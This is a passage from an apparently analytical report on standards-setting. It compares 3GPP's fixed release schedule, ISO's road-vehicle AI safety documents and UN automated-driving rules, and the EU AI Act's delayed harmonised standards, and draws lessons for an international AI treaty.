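The groups also try to choose work that will fit within a release. 3GPP has acknowledged that the first ideas for a release are often too big and that agreeing on the content is often painful. According to Qualcomm (2025), a chip maker that takes part in the work, 3GPP agreed not to approve any study for the 5G part of Release 20 that would take up the whole release. The aim was for companies to finish the work within the release and not pass it on to the next.

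3GPP's fixed release schedule probably makes holding out in a dispute less attractive. In an ISO committee, a disagreement over one clause can delay the whole standard and, under the 2026 Directives, eventually lead to its cancellation. In 3GPP, a dispute over one feature mainly puts that feature at risk. A company that refuses to compromise may have to wait 15 to 24 months for the next freeze while its competitors' features go ahead.

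### Decisions without consensus

3GPP groups can proceed without full consensus by recording a working agreement, a tentative decision that lets engineers move on to the next step. According to 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements*, challenges to a working agreement go to the chair and normally lead to a formal vote at the earliest possible meeting.

The *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024) includes rules for voting in technical groups and for appeals, although Devopedia says 3GPP does not vote at its meetings. Delegates probably settle most questions by negotiation, knowing that a vote is possible if they fail. A working agreement can thus prevent an objection from stopping the work for a whole meeting cycle.

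When it is unclear whether an ISO draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote can move the whole draft to the enquiry stage. A working agreement, by contrast, can settle a single technical choice early on.

### Corrections and publication

After a release is frozen, 3GPP normally allows only essential corrections, such as a fix for an error that occurs often and causes serious malfunctions. It can correct the same error in each release where it appears. New functions have to wait for a later release unless a meeting agrees by consensus on an exception. 3GPP expects a considerable number of corrections for at least two years after a release's end date, so a completed release may still contain many errors.

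3GPP specifications separate corrections from new functions in the way they cite one another. If one cites another without naming a version, the citation refers to the latest version in the same release, so the reader gets the corrections without the next release's new functions. Treaty drafters might want a similar distinction, because correcting an error in a test is much less contentious than adding a duty.

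3GPP is not a legal entity, and its partner bodies publish the approved specifications as their own standards, each by its own procedure. ETSI, the European partner, published the 3GPP working methods this way. Companies don't have to wait for that step, because 3GPP posts approved texts, and often drafts, on a public server. Manufacturers build equipment almost in parallel with the writing of the specifications. Users of SC 42's standards have to wait for formal publication and usually buy the text.

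### Why companies pay for speed

The main reason is that phones have to work with network equipment from several suppliers, at home and abroad, so a late specification delays products that companies want to sell.

Patents provide another reward, because a company that contributes a successful idea can earn money from competitors' phones as well as its own. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the specification without using the invention it covers, and its owner can charge royalties to manufacturers that use the standard. Qualcomm, for example, has a large licensing business alongside its chip sales. Companies declare such patents to ETSI, which lists them publicly but does not check whether they are essential.

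Royalties can also make companies fight harder over standards. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a larger reward for winning lengthens a dispute, and commercial interest slowed standards at the IETF. 3GPP's fixed dates may limit this delay by giving companies more to lose if they keep arguing past a release's freeze date.

Companies also pay people to do this work as their main job. Puneet Jain, who chairs the services and architecture group, is a senior director of standards at Intel. Wanshi Chen, who chaired the radio group until 2025, leads cellular standards at Apple. The 2026 calendar for radio delegates had five international meetings in the 15 weeks between late August and early December, with working-group meetings in Maastricht, South Korea and Calgary and plenaries in Madrid and Boston. Under older 3GPP guidance, delegates who miss three meetings in a row come off the list of active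 participants.

An AI committee that adopted 3GPP's timetable but kept ISO's part-time volunteers would probably just miss more deadlines.

### Ten years between generations

Although releases come out steadily, new generations of mobile technology have been about ten years apart, and the releases in between mostly improve and extend the current generation. According to Devopedia, engineers began the 4G project in December 2004, and Release 8, the first 4G release, followed in 2008. Release 15, the first for 5G, froze in 2019, and Release 21, the first for 6G, should freeze at the end of 2028.

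6G is following the same pattern. Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G* reports that the 6G work in Release 20 will produce only technical reports. The first formal specifications should come in Release 21, according to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards*, and 3GPP approved the timetable for that release in Singapore in June 2026. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026) gives these milestones:

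- a first functional freeze in March 2027
- a checkpoint in March 2028, when 80% of the work towards the next freeze should be done
- a second freeze in June 2028
- the final protocol freeze in December 2028
- the code freeze in March 2029

Qualcomm (2026) puts approval of the main 6G radio project in March 2027, 21 months before the protocol freeze. Release 20 opened in March 2024, so companies will have spent five years on studies and specifications by the time the code is final.

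3GPP can shorten the wait by dividing a generation into parts. The first part of Release 15, delivered in late 2017, covered 5G radio equipment attached to existing 4G networks. The specifications for complete 5G networks followed, and then a "late drop" added further ways to move from 4G to 5G. Light Reading's *Another set of 5G standards was just released* treats it as noteworthy that the schedule included such a late part at all. Operators could start with the parts they needed most. The 6G milestones listed above include no such early part.

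### Planned designs and designs made elsewhere

3GPP can set a freeze date 30 months ahead partly because its members decide what to standardise. They choose the next network's functions, write the specifications and then sell products based on them. Much of the design also carries over from the previous generation. In *Building the 6G standard*, Montojo (2026), Qualcomm's vice president for technical standards, writes that 5G technologies will form the foundation of the 6G radio interface, the link between phones and base stations.

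The plan is less settled on AI's role in the network. *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses* (Tomás, 2026) reported in October that 3GPP was still studying three options for the 6G core, the central part of the network. AI could be built into the existing network functions, have a domain of its own or work through software agents. Báo Mới's *Tiêu chuẩn 6G toàn cầu trước nguy cơ chia rẽ*, citing the research firm Omdia, describes three competing designs that had emerged by August. It also reports that 17 large operators published a joint call for a practical upgrade path that protects their existing equipment.

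Release 21 will be a better test of the fixed release schedule than a routine 5G release. If the groups cannot agree on an AI design by mid-2028, they will have to leave it out, standardise a simpler version or move the date.

AI standards committees face this problem more often and have less control over it. OpenAI and Google do not wait for SC 42 to specify a model before they train it. Even if SC 42 published a release every 18 months, the top place on Epoch AI's index would, at the recent rate, change about 11 times between releases. The committee could set the date of its next release but would have only a rough idea of which models it would apply to.

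### What AI committees could copy

Several of 3GPP's rules are not specific to mobile telephones. An AI committee could freeze its work on fixed dates, move unfinished items to the next release, limit extensions to a few months and study future subjects while finishing current ones. It could also separate corrections from new requirements and put approved texts online immediately. ISO and IEC already limit the length of a project, but they have no next release to which they can move late work.

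Suppose a committee plans a release of ten test methods, with the next release due 18 months later. Nine are ready on time, but one needs nine more months, too long for a 3GPP-style exception. Postponing the whole release would delay all ten tests by nine months each, a total of 90 months. Keeping the date would delay only the unfinished test, by 18 months. Postponing is better only if the late test matters more than the other nine combined.

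The hardest AI test to agree on might be the one for the most dangerous capability, a problem that would be unusual for phone features. A standard released on schedule without that test could give a false impression of safety.

Safety tests are more likely than phone features to be postponed repeatedly because the incentives differ. The sponsor of a late phone feature usually loses sales or royalties, so it has good reason to finish, whereas a developer that dislikes a safety test gains when the test moves to the next release. A committee with fixed dates could then deliver every release on time while repeatedly postponing the most contested requirements. Governments could reduce the incentive to delay by deciding in advance what applies if a test is missing, such as an interim test written by a public agency. The committee would then have only partial control over the decision.

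A further difficulty is that 3GPP's rules allow specifications for testing equipment to come out after the main release, and 3GPP warns that they may lag by some considerable time. This delay is tolerable when companies already want their products to connect, but in a treaty on frontier models, the test may be the main thing that governments need from the standard. An AI committee therefore could not count a release as complete without its test specifications.

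Patent royalties would also be hard to reproduce. A company can earn little from a method for finding dangerous behaviour in its own models, and few people would want it to charge rivals to use the method. Governments could replace some of this reward by funding full-time experts, but they would probably have to keep paying for as long as the releases continued.

A fixed release schedule should transfer best to protocols for AI agents. Developers of agents that exchange messages and tasks have some of the same reasons to agree on standards as phone makers, and with dated releases they would know when to build the next version. 3GPP may write some of these protocols itself, because the 6G work includes ways for AI agents to find one another and connect to outside systems.

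Of the proposals already discussed, Miotti and Wasil's plan for AI treaty parties to reconsider a computation threshold at least once a year is the closest to 3GPP's fixed release schedule. Both set the time of a decision in advance, but the plan concerns a single figure that governments set themselves. It would also need a rule for what happens if governments cannot agree that year. 3GPP leaves unfinished features out of a release. Doing the same with a computation threshold would mean keeping the old number or having none.

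## Road vehicle standards for machine learning

Road vehicles are a closer comparison for AI safety than mobile telephones, because their main standards exist to limit harm. The sector also has decades of experience in safety engineering, and its regulators want standards they can use. Even so, ISO did not publish its first document devoted to AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, until December 2024, about nine years after cars on the road began using neural networks to help with steering.

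The main documents before and after it are listed below. UL 4600 comes from Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety organisation, and the others from ISO.

| Document | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, first edition | 2011 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 26262, second edition | 2018 | The same, extended to trucks, buses and motorcycles |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | 2019 | Hazards that arise without a fault |
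| UL 4600 | 2020, revised in 2022 and 2023 | The safety case for vehicles that drive themselves |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Full International Standard replacing ISO/PAS 21448 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | AI in safety-related vehicle systems |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Safety of automated driving systems |
| ISO 8800, parts 1 and 2 | Projects registered in October 2026 | Revision of ISO/PAS 8800 as an International Standard |

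### Why machine learning did not fit ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Developers first identify hazards, such as a car braking hard for no reason. They rate each one by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Hazards with higher ratings require stricter engineering. Developers then turn the hazards into requirements and trace each requirement to the part that fulfils it and to a test of that part.

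This works well when people have designed every part. Suppose an emergency brake must operate when an obstacle is closer than a set distance. An engineer can point to the lines of code that compare the two distances, a colleague can review them, and a test can check values just above and just below the limit.

In a neural network that recognises pedestrians, no single line of code or numerical weight corresponds to a requirement. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of weights until the network's answers fit a collection of labelled images. Reviewing the code reveals little, because the code mostly multiplies and adds. ISO 26262 also recommends measuring how much of a program's code the tests have run, but a single image can run nearly all of a network's code without showing how the network will treat the next image.

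Requirements are also hard to write, because nobody can list everything a pedestrian might look like. The training images therefore serve as part of the specification. If they include few people in wheelchairs, the effect is similar to omitting a requirement, but the omission does not appear in any document.

The 2018 edition left this problem largely open. On 21 October 2024, ISO registered a project for a new edition of Part 7, which covers production and operation, according to *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* (2024). If the project takes 36 to 40 months, the new edition will appear about nine years after the 2018 one.

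### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, so it offers little help when a camera works as designed but fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448 deals with such cases, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that come from an incomplete specification, the limits of a sensor or algorithm, and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

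Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazardous situations by improving the system or restricting where it may operate. They also search for unknown hazardous situations through simulation and road tests, and must argue that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably small. This approach suits neural networks better than tracing requirements does, because it allows for a system behaving badly in a situation nobody thought of.

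Guidance on machine learning remained a small part of ISO 21448. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) places it in a section of an annex, and also lists the then unfinished ISO/PAS 8800 and a fuller annex in the planned ISO/TS 5083.

UL 4600, published in 2020, went further by requiring a safety case for the vehicle that addresses specified topics, including machine learning. It lets the manufacturer choose the technology and set the pass criteria. UL has also revised it faster than ISO revises its standards, issuing new editions in 2022 and 2023.

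### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related vehicle systems that use AI. It addresses wrong outputs as well as ordinary faults, and so brings together concerns from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It has 172 pages and concentrates on machine learning. For a pedestrian detector, the main demands would be these:

- Developers must derive requirements for the AI component from hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. They then choose ways of measuring performance and thresholds that the component has to meet.
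- They must treat the data as part of the design. The training and test images need to be accurate and to represent the places, weather and people the car will meet.
- They must build a safety argument that connects these requirements, the data, the design and the test results to the claim that the remaining risk is reasonable.
- They must monitor the system in use, because roads and traffic change and unexpected situations will appear after sale.

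Accuracy alone is not enough for a safety argument. A network that processes 30 images a second and recognises a pedestrian correctly in 99.99% of them will miss the pedestrian in about one image every five and a half minutes while somebody is in view. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because a single missed image rarely causes a crash. Misses are also not independent. A network that fails to recognise somebody carrying a large box will probably fail again a thirtieth of a second later, so the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row is much higher than the one in 10⁴⁰ it would be if misses were independent. The manufacturer therefore has to show how often such runs happen, and what a second sensor or a cautious speed would do about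 them.

ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021 (ISO, *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2021). The committee draft completed its stage on 27 March 2024 (ISO, 2024), and ISO published the PAS on 13 December. The project took 39 months, although a PAS is meant for urgent needs. SC 42's full International Standards have taken a median of 40 months. Agreeing on a committee draft took more than 30 of the 39 months, so the lighter form of approval could not have saved much time.

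### End-to-end driving models and large models

ISO/PAS 8800 is deliberately general. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers the principles of established and well-understood machine learning but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. Car makers mostly use deep networks.

The gap is wider for end-to-end driving, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer and brake. In an older design, engineers can test the pedestrian detector separately from the route planner and write a requirement for what passes between them. An end-to-end model may have no such boundary, so developers have to test much more of its behaviour on the whole driving task.

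Tesla was offering customers an end-to-end version of its driver-assistance software in early 2024, before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to consider whether end-to-end models need their own rules. According to a summary of its paper on the website GlobalAutoRegs, Japan acknowledged that these models respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on expensive detailed maps. But it said investigators have limited insight into the models' decisions, may be unable to reproduce a failure and would find it hard to trace an accident to its cause. Japan proposed identifying the issues, then discussing possible requirements, and then drafting amendments.

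A car maker that adapts a large language or vision model trained by another company may not know what was in the original training data, which would make it hard to meet the data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800. The specification covers a vehicle's interactions with AI outside it, but not the development of that AI. If a car took driving advice from a large model in a data centre, the car maker would have to consider the effect of bad advice, but the model's developer could use ISO/PAS 8800 only as a reference.

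### The 2026 revision

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publication, according to ISO's record of the document's stages. The committee had considered keeping the revision as a PAS in two parts, but in March it chose full International Standards instead. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) shows this change for the second part.

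Both new projects entered the programme on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) covers definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) contains a safety lifecycle and general requirements that do not depend on a particular AI technology. Later parts can cover particular methods, such as machine learning, or new ones. This resembles the division that Roberts and Ziosi recommend between a stable standard and quicker specifications, except that the same committee would write both.

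A PAS lasts six years at most, so ISO/PAS 8800 must be replaced by December 2030 or lapse. The projects began two days after the new Directives took effect, and a project that used all its permitted 36 months before the approval stage could still be published in about March 2030. With the one-year extension, publication could slip to March 2031, three months after the PAS lapses. The method-specific parts would probably take longer.

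Work on two supporting Technical Reports began on 2 June 2026. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) describes a report that will work through examples, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) describes one on evaluation. Manufacturers therefore had the general requirements for almost a year and a half before ISO started work on common ways to measure whether they had met them.

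ISO also moved early to revise ISO/TS 5083, which covers the whole automated driving system. It published the specification in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December. The guidance applies to Level 3, where a person must take over when prompted, and Level 4, where nobody needs to be ready to take over, at least in limited areas. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), the specification exempts any system already in operation or development when it was published. This spares companies from redoing finished work but leaves out the robotaxis that were already carrying passengers.

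### The UN regulation on automated driving

Countries write most of their international vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported. It passed two versions because its members belong to two treaties:

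- UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Each member begins its own process for bringing the text into national law. If it decides it cannot, it gives the forum written notice of the reason.

Drafting the regulation took five years, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Canada's delegate said the forum's first steps on automated driving went back a decade.

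The last step is much quicker than Kyoto's. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of Regulation 185 on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. Kyoto's amendment, by contrast, had to wait for parties to accept it. Governments can still opt out of the regulation individually. Drafters of an AI treaty could copy this objection rule whether or not they delegate anything to a standards body.

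The forum also uses the procedure routinely. Before the June vote, its expert groups had prepared 93 proposals to amend older regulations to fit automated vehicles, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the two new regulations rely more on a manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on strict test methods with pass marks. Manufacturers validate the driving system through simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, then submit the safety case. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads work on safe autonomy at Warwick, praised this approach as technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

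The manufacturer's evidence must therefore supply much of the detail that an ISO standard might provide. An approval authority would presumably accept an argument based on ISO/PAS 8800, but another manufacturer could argue its case differently, and two authorities might then judge similar cars by different standards of proof. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions that matched no requirement. The forum has tried to reduce such differences with a guidance document dated 13 November. An earlier draft stated that the guidance added no new obligations.

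Countries can fill gaps in the global rules with their own standards. China's industry ministry said that its mandatory national standards would build on the global text with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). This may give Chinese authorities firmer tests, but it brings back some of the variation between countries that the global rules were meant to remove.

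### How regulators are using the ISO documents

The forum has a separate group on AI in vehicles, which had a draft reference document in August 2026. The draft describes risks at each stage of an AI system's life and draws on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for ways to manage them. The group had asked for more time, and the forum extended the group's mandate by a year so that it could submit a formal version in June 2027, according to papers on GlobalAutoRegs.

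In October the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The proposal follows ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Regulators would not have to write AI tests for each product or reapprove a vehicle whenever its model changed. At present a retrained model counts as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again and release through a controlled software update. The proposal would speed up improvements but make authorities more dependent on the manufacturer's own procedures.

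### Two lags

October 2015 is a reasonable date for the first commercial use of neural networks in driving. Tesla then switched on Autopilot, a feature that steered on motorways under the driver's supervision, using a camera system from the supplier Mobileye that ran neural networks. The lags run from there:

| From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, October 2015 | UL 4600, with requirements on machine learning, April 2020 | 4.5 years |
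| Autopilot, October 2015 | ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024 | 9 years 2 months |
| ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024 | Draft UN reference document that draws on it, August 2026 | 20 months |
| ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024 | Planned formal version, June 2027 | 30 months |

Almost six of the nine years between Autopilot and ISO/PAS 8800 passed before ISO registered the project, and drafting took just over three. Most of the period counted as drafting time (*S*) in the earlier sum therefore passed before drafting began. If the committee had worked twice as fast, the document would have come out about 20 months earlier, still more than seven years after Autopilot. Starting in 2018, when ISO revised ISO 26262, would have saved more time.

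The second lag may never end in a binding rule that requires ISO/PAS 8800, because the UN document only describes practices. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for approving fully automated vehicles 28 months before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, took effect in September 2024, almost three months before the standard. Because vehicle regulators did not wait for a machine-learning standard, they avoided the kind of postponement that the EU's AI Act needed.

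### Interim documents or a decade's delay

On the favourable reading, the sector always had usable guidance. Engineers could apply ISO 26262 to the hardware and conventional software, and from 2019 they could use ISO/PAS 21448 for failures of perception. UL 4600 then gave them a way to argue that a whole vehicle was safe. ISO issued its documents as specifications first, learned from their use and converted one of them into a full standard within about three years. François Guichard, secretary of the forum's working party on automated vehicles, argued in The Star's *UN* (2024) that regulators were settling the rules before the vehicles arrived, as they had done for electric cars.

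Guichard's claim holds for driverless cars in most of Europe. It is weaker in the United States, where Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, and it does not hold for driver assistance. Supervised systems were already common when he spoke, three months before the UN rules for them took effect.

The critical view focuses on what the interim documents left out. For nine years, manufacturers sold cars with neural networks while ISO had no document on how to choose training data or set a threshold for a network's errors. Each company decided for itself, and outsiders had no common way to judge the results. ISO/PAS 8800 left the details of deep networks to later work, and by the time it was published, the industry was already moving to end-to-end models. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, describes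 even the UN rules as the start of a framework that still has to evolve.

The critical reading is more convincing for machine learning itself, though the favourable one is more convincing for vehicle safety as a whole. Nobody can say how many crashes an earlier standard would have prevented, since companies had their own methods and regulators could still order recalls. But the delay cannot be blamed on a lack of expertise, interest from regulators or earlier standards to build on, and AI developers have less of all three.

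Vehicle regulators also have an advantage that the drafters of a treaty on frontier models would not. Driving stays much the same when the technology changes, so a rule that a car must not hit a pedestrian applies equally to a 2015 detector and a 2026 end-to-end model, and only the evidence of compliance has to change. A frontier model's next version may be able to do things that no earlier rule or test anticipated, which makes it much harder to write a technology-neutral requirement and leave the developer to prove that the model meets it.

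## The EU AI Act as a test of delegation to standards bodies

The European Union built standards into its AI Act, whereas vehicle regulators wrote their rules on automated driving without waiting for ISO. In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. The first of them gained legal effect 41 months later, on 14 October 2026, and by then the EU had postponed the duties that firms needed the standards for. The requests, the deadlines and much of the argument are public, which makes the Act the best-documented recent trial of delegating AI rules to standards bodies.

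### General requirements and detailed standards

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, but the requirements are general. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no minimum accuracy for a system that ranks job applicants and no method for measuring it.

Harmonised standards supply this detail through a procedure the EU has used for product laws since 1985:

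1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which can decline it.
2. The standards body drafts the text, opens it to public comment and adopts it.
3. The Commission checks the text against the law and the request.
4. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

A finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal of the European Union. From then on, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions, authorities that doubt whether a firm following the standard complies with the law have to prove that it does not.

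Firms may comply without a standard, but this usually costs more. The provider of a biometric system, for example, can assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or technical rules the Commission wrote in their place. Otherwise it must use an outside assessor.

### From the request to the first citation

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they had set up in June 2021. JTC 21's slides in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give the original deadline. The second request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

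The first finished standard was EN 18286, on quality management. The opening date of its public enquiry comes from Longterm Wiki and fits the October 2025 date on the draft. The approval date comes from iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step | Months since first request |
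|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission sends its first request | – | 0 |
| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report "significant delays" | 16 | 16 |
| April 2025 | The original deadline passes | 7 | 23 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission adopts a second request | 2 | 25 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure | 4 | 29 |
| 30 October 2025 | The enquiry on the draft, prEN 18286, opens | Less than 1 | 29 |
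| 11 June 2026 | The formal approval stage closes | 7 | 37 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC issue EN 18286:2026 | 1 | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission cites it in the Official Journal | 3 | 41 |

The second deadline is unclear. The Commission's decision gives 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the date of the decision, but JTC 21's slides give August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the earlier date for every standard. If the later date applied, EN 18286 was on time and the standards for the other areas were late.

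Drafting (*S* in the earlier sum) took 38 months from the first request, and recognition (*R*) took three. The drafting time supports the critics of delegation, because JTC 21 was about as slow as SC 42, whose median is 40 months, although SC 42's count starts when a project is approved. Advocates can point to the recognition time, since a single Commission decision gave the standard effect in 27 countries without a parliamentary vote.

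### Reasons for the delay

In its slides, JTC 21 attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts new to writing standards. Adam Leon Smith adds in a newsletter post that the EU was requesting standards in areas with no established good practice to write down. His point supports Roberts and Ziosi's view that formal bodies should wait until a matter has settled before standardising it.

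The EU's timetable also contributed to the delay. The Commission made its first request 14 months before the Act entered into force, so the committee started work from a proposal that legislators were still changing. The Commission later had to replace the request, partly to match the final text. Starting early probably saved some time anyway. If JTC 21 had waited for the finished law in August 2024 and then taken the same 38 months, EN 18286 would have come out in October 2027.

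The European Commission checked the drafts as the work went on. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Such reviews probably shorten the final check, but the corrections add to the drafting time.

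The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for quality management, but decided that its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gets no presumption of conformity, although the draft of EN 18286 included an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. This weakens one argument for delegation, that a treaty can rely on existing standards, because a standard may cover the right subject and still not fit the duty in the treaty.

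Harmonised standards also arrive late in other sectors. Smith points out that makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Cement changes far more slowly than AI, so fast-moving technology cannot fully explain why committees are slow.

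### The measures of October 2025

As a first step, on 30 September 2025, the technical boards that supervise CEN and CENELEC's committees stopped registering new AI projects that did not directly support the Act, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The pause was to last until the committee writing the requested standards had finished the enquiries on them and dealt with the comments. The boards acknowledged that some of the blocked proposals met a market need, so the pause shifted part of the delay from the requested standards to other work.

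Two weeks later the boards agreed two exceptional measures:

- If a draft passes its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without the Formal Vote, the final ballot of their national members.
- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts.

EN 18286 seems to have benefited from the first measure. Its catalogue entry shows the formal approval stage opening and closing on the same day, 11 June 2026, which suggests that no ballot took place. The due date listed for that stage is 2 December 2026. If that reflects the ordinary timetable, the measure saved almost six months, which is useful but small next to the 29 months that had passed before the enquiry opened.

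Skipping the vote also has a drawback. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, comments from the enquiry will wait for the next version, which JTC 21 will begin as soon as the current one is out. The committee in effect publishes a text that it already expects to revise, and the Commission would have to cite the new edition separately.

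The drafting group caused more anger. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, described the decision as unprecedented and reported strong opposition from specialists working on the standards. The next day, leaders of several standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus procedure, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Others wanted to pause until it was clear how the European standards would fit with SC 42's, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy*.

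CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary and that the group would only finish texts the working groups had begun. Each draft would go back to its working group "for information and final comments" and then to a public enquiry open to every national member.

The project leaders think consensus should form during drafting, when experts can still change the substance, while CEN and CENELEC consider a positive enquiry enough. The enquiry protects countries, since their national bodies can vote a draft down. It gives less protection to a small organisation that fails to persuade a national body, especially if its comment then waits for the next edition. It won't be clear whether the drafting group saved time until its six drafts are published. The progress of EN 18286 doesn't help answer that question, because the standard was already about to enter its enquiry when the boards met.

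The episode supports critics of delegation. The boards cut these safeguards under pressure from a legal deadline, and a treaty with a fixed start date would create similar pressure.

### The nine areas without a standard

EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. When the Commission cited it in October 2026, these nine still had no cited standard:

- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
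- record keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements

JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, planned to cover the AI Act's requirements with a framework for trustworthy AI, standards on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, and narrower standards on topics such as datasets, bias and computer vision. The risk management standard was still a working draft when prEN 18286, the draft standard on quality management, went out for enquiry.

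In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC hoped to have the key standards available by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 to gain legal effect by 2 December 2027, when the first of the postponed duties begin. A draft that entered enquiry that late would leave firms no time to adapt before the duties applied.

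The first standard to appear is a process standard. The draft requires providers to assign responsibilities, manage data, control changes, monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents, and its drafters could borrow from older quality standards such as ISO 9001. Standards for accuracy and robustness, which require a committee to agree on how to measure a system's performance, are among those still unfinished. Roberts and Ziosi would predict this order, but one finished standard is weak evidence, and the standard for risk management, which is also largely a matter of process, is late too.

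### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties on 19 November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. It postponed the duties by 16 months for standalone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for systems built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

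The legislators attributed the postponement to the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and the late appointment of national authorities. They wrote that these delays "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the duties and could significantly raise compliance costs. Without the postponement, the duties would have applied for ten weeks before the first standard gave a presumption of conformity, and nine areas would still have had no such standard.

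The late standards were only one cause, and the Commission shares the responsibility. When harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission may write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. But in February 2026, about ten months after the original deadline for the standards, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, although it might issue guidance. A treaty with a similar fallback therefore needs a date on which somebody must start writing the fallback rules.

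The Commission originally proposed to start the duties a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Firms can plan around these, but the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready.

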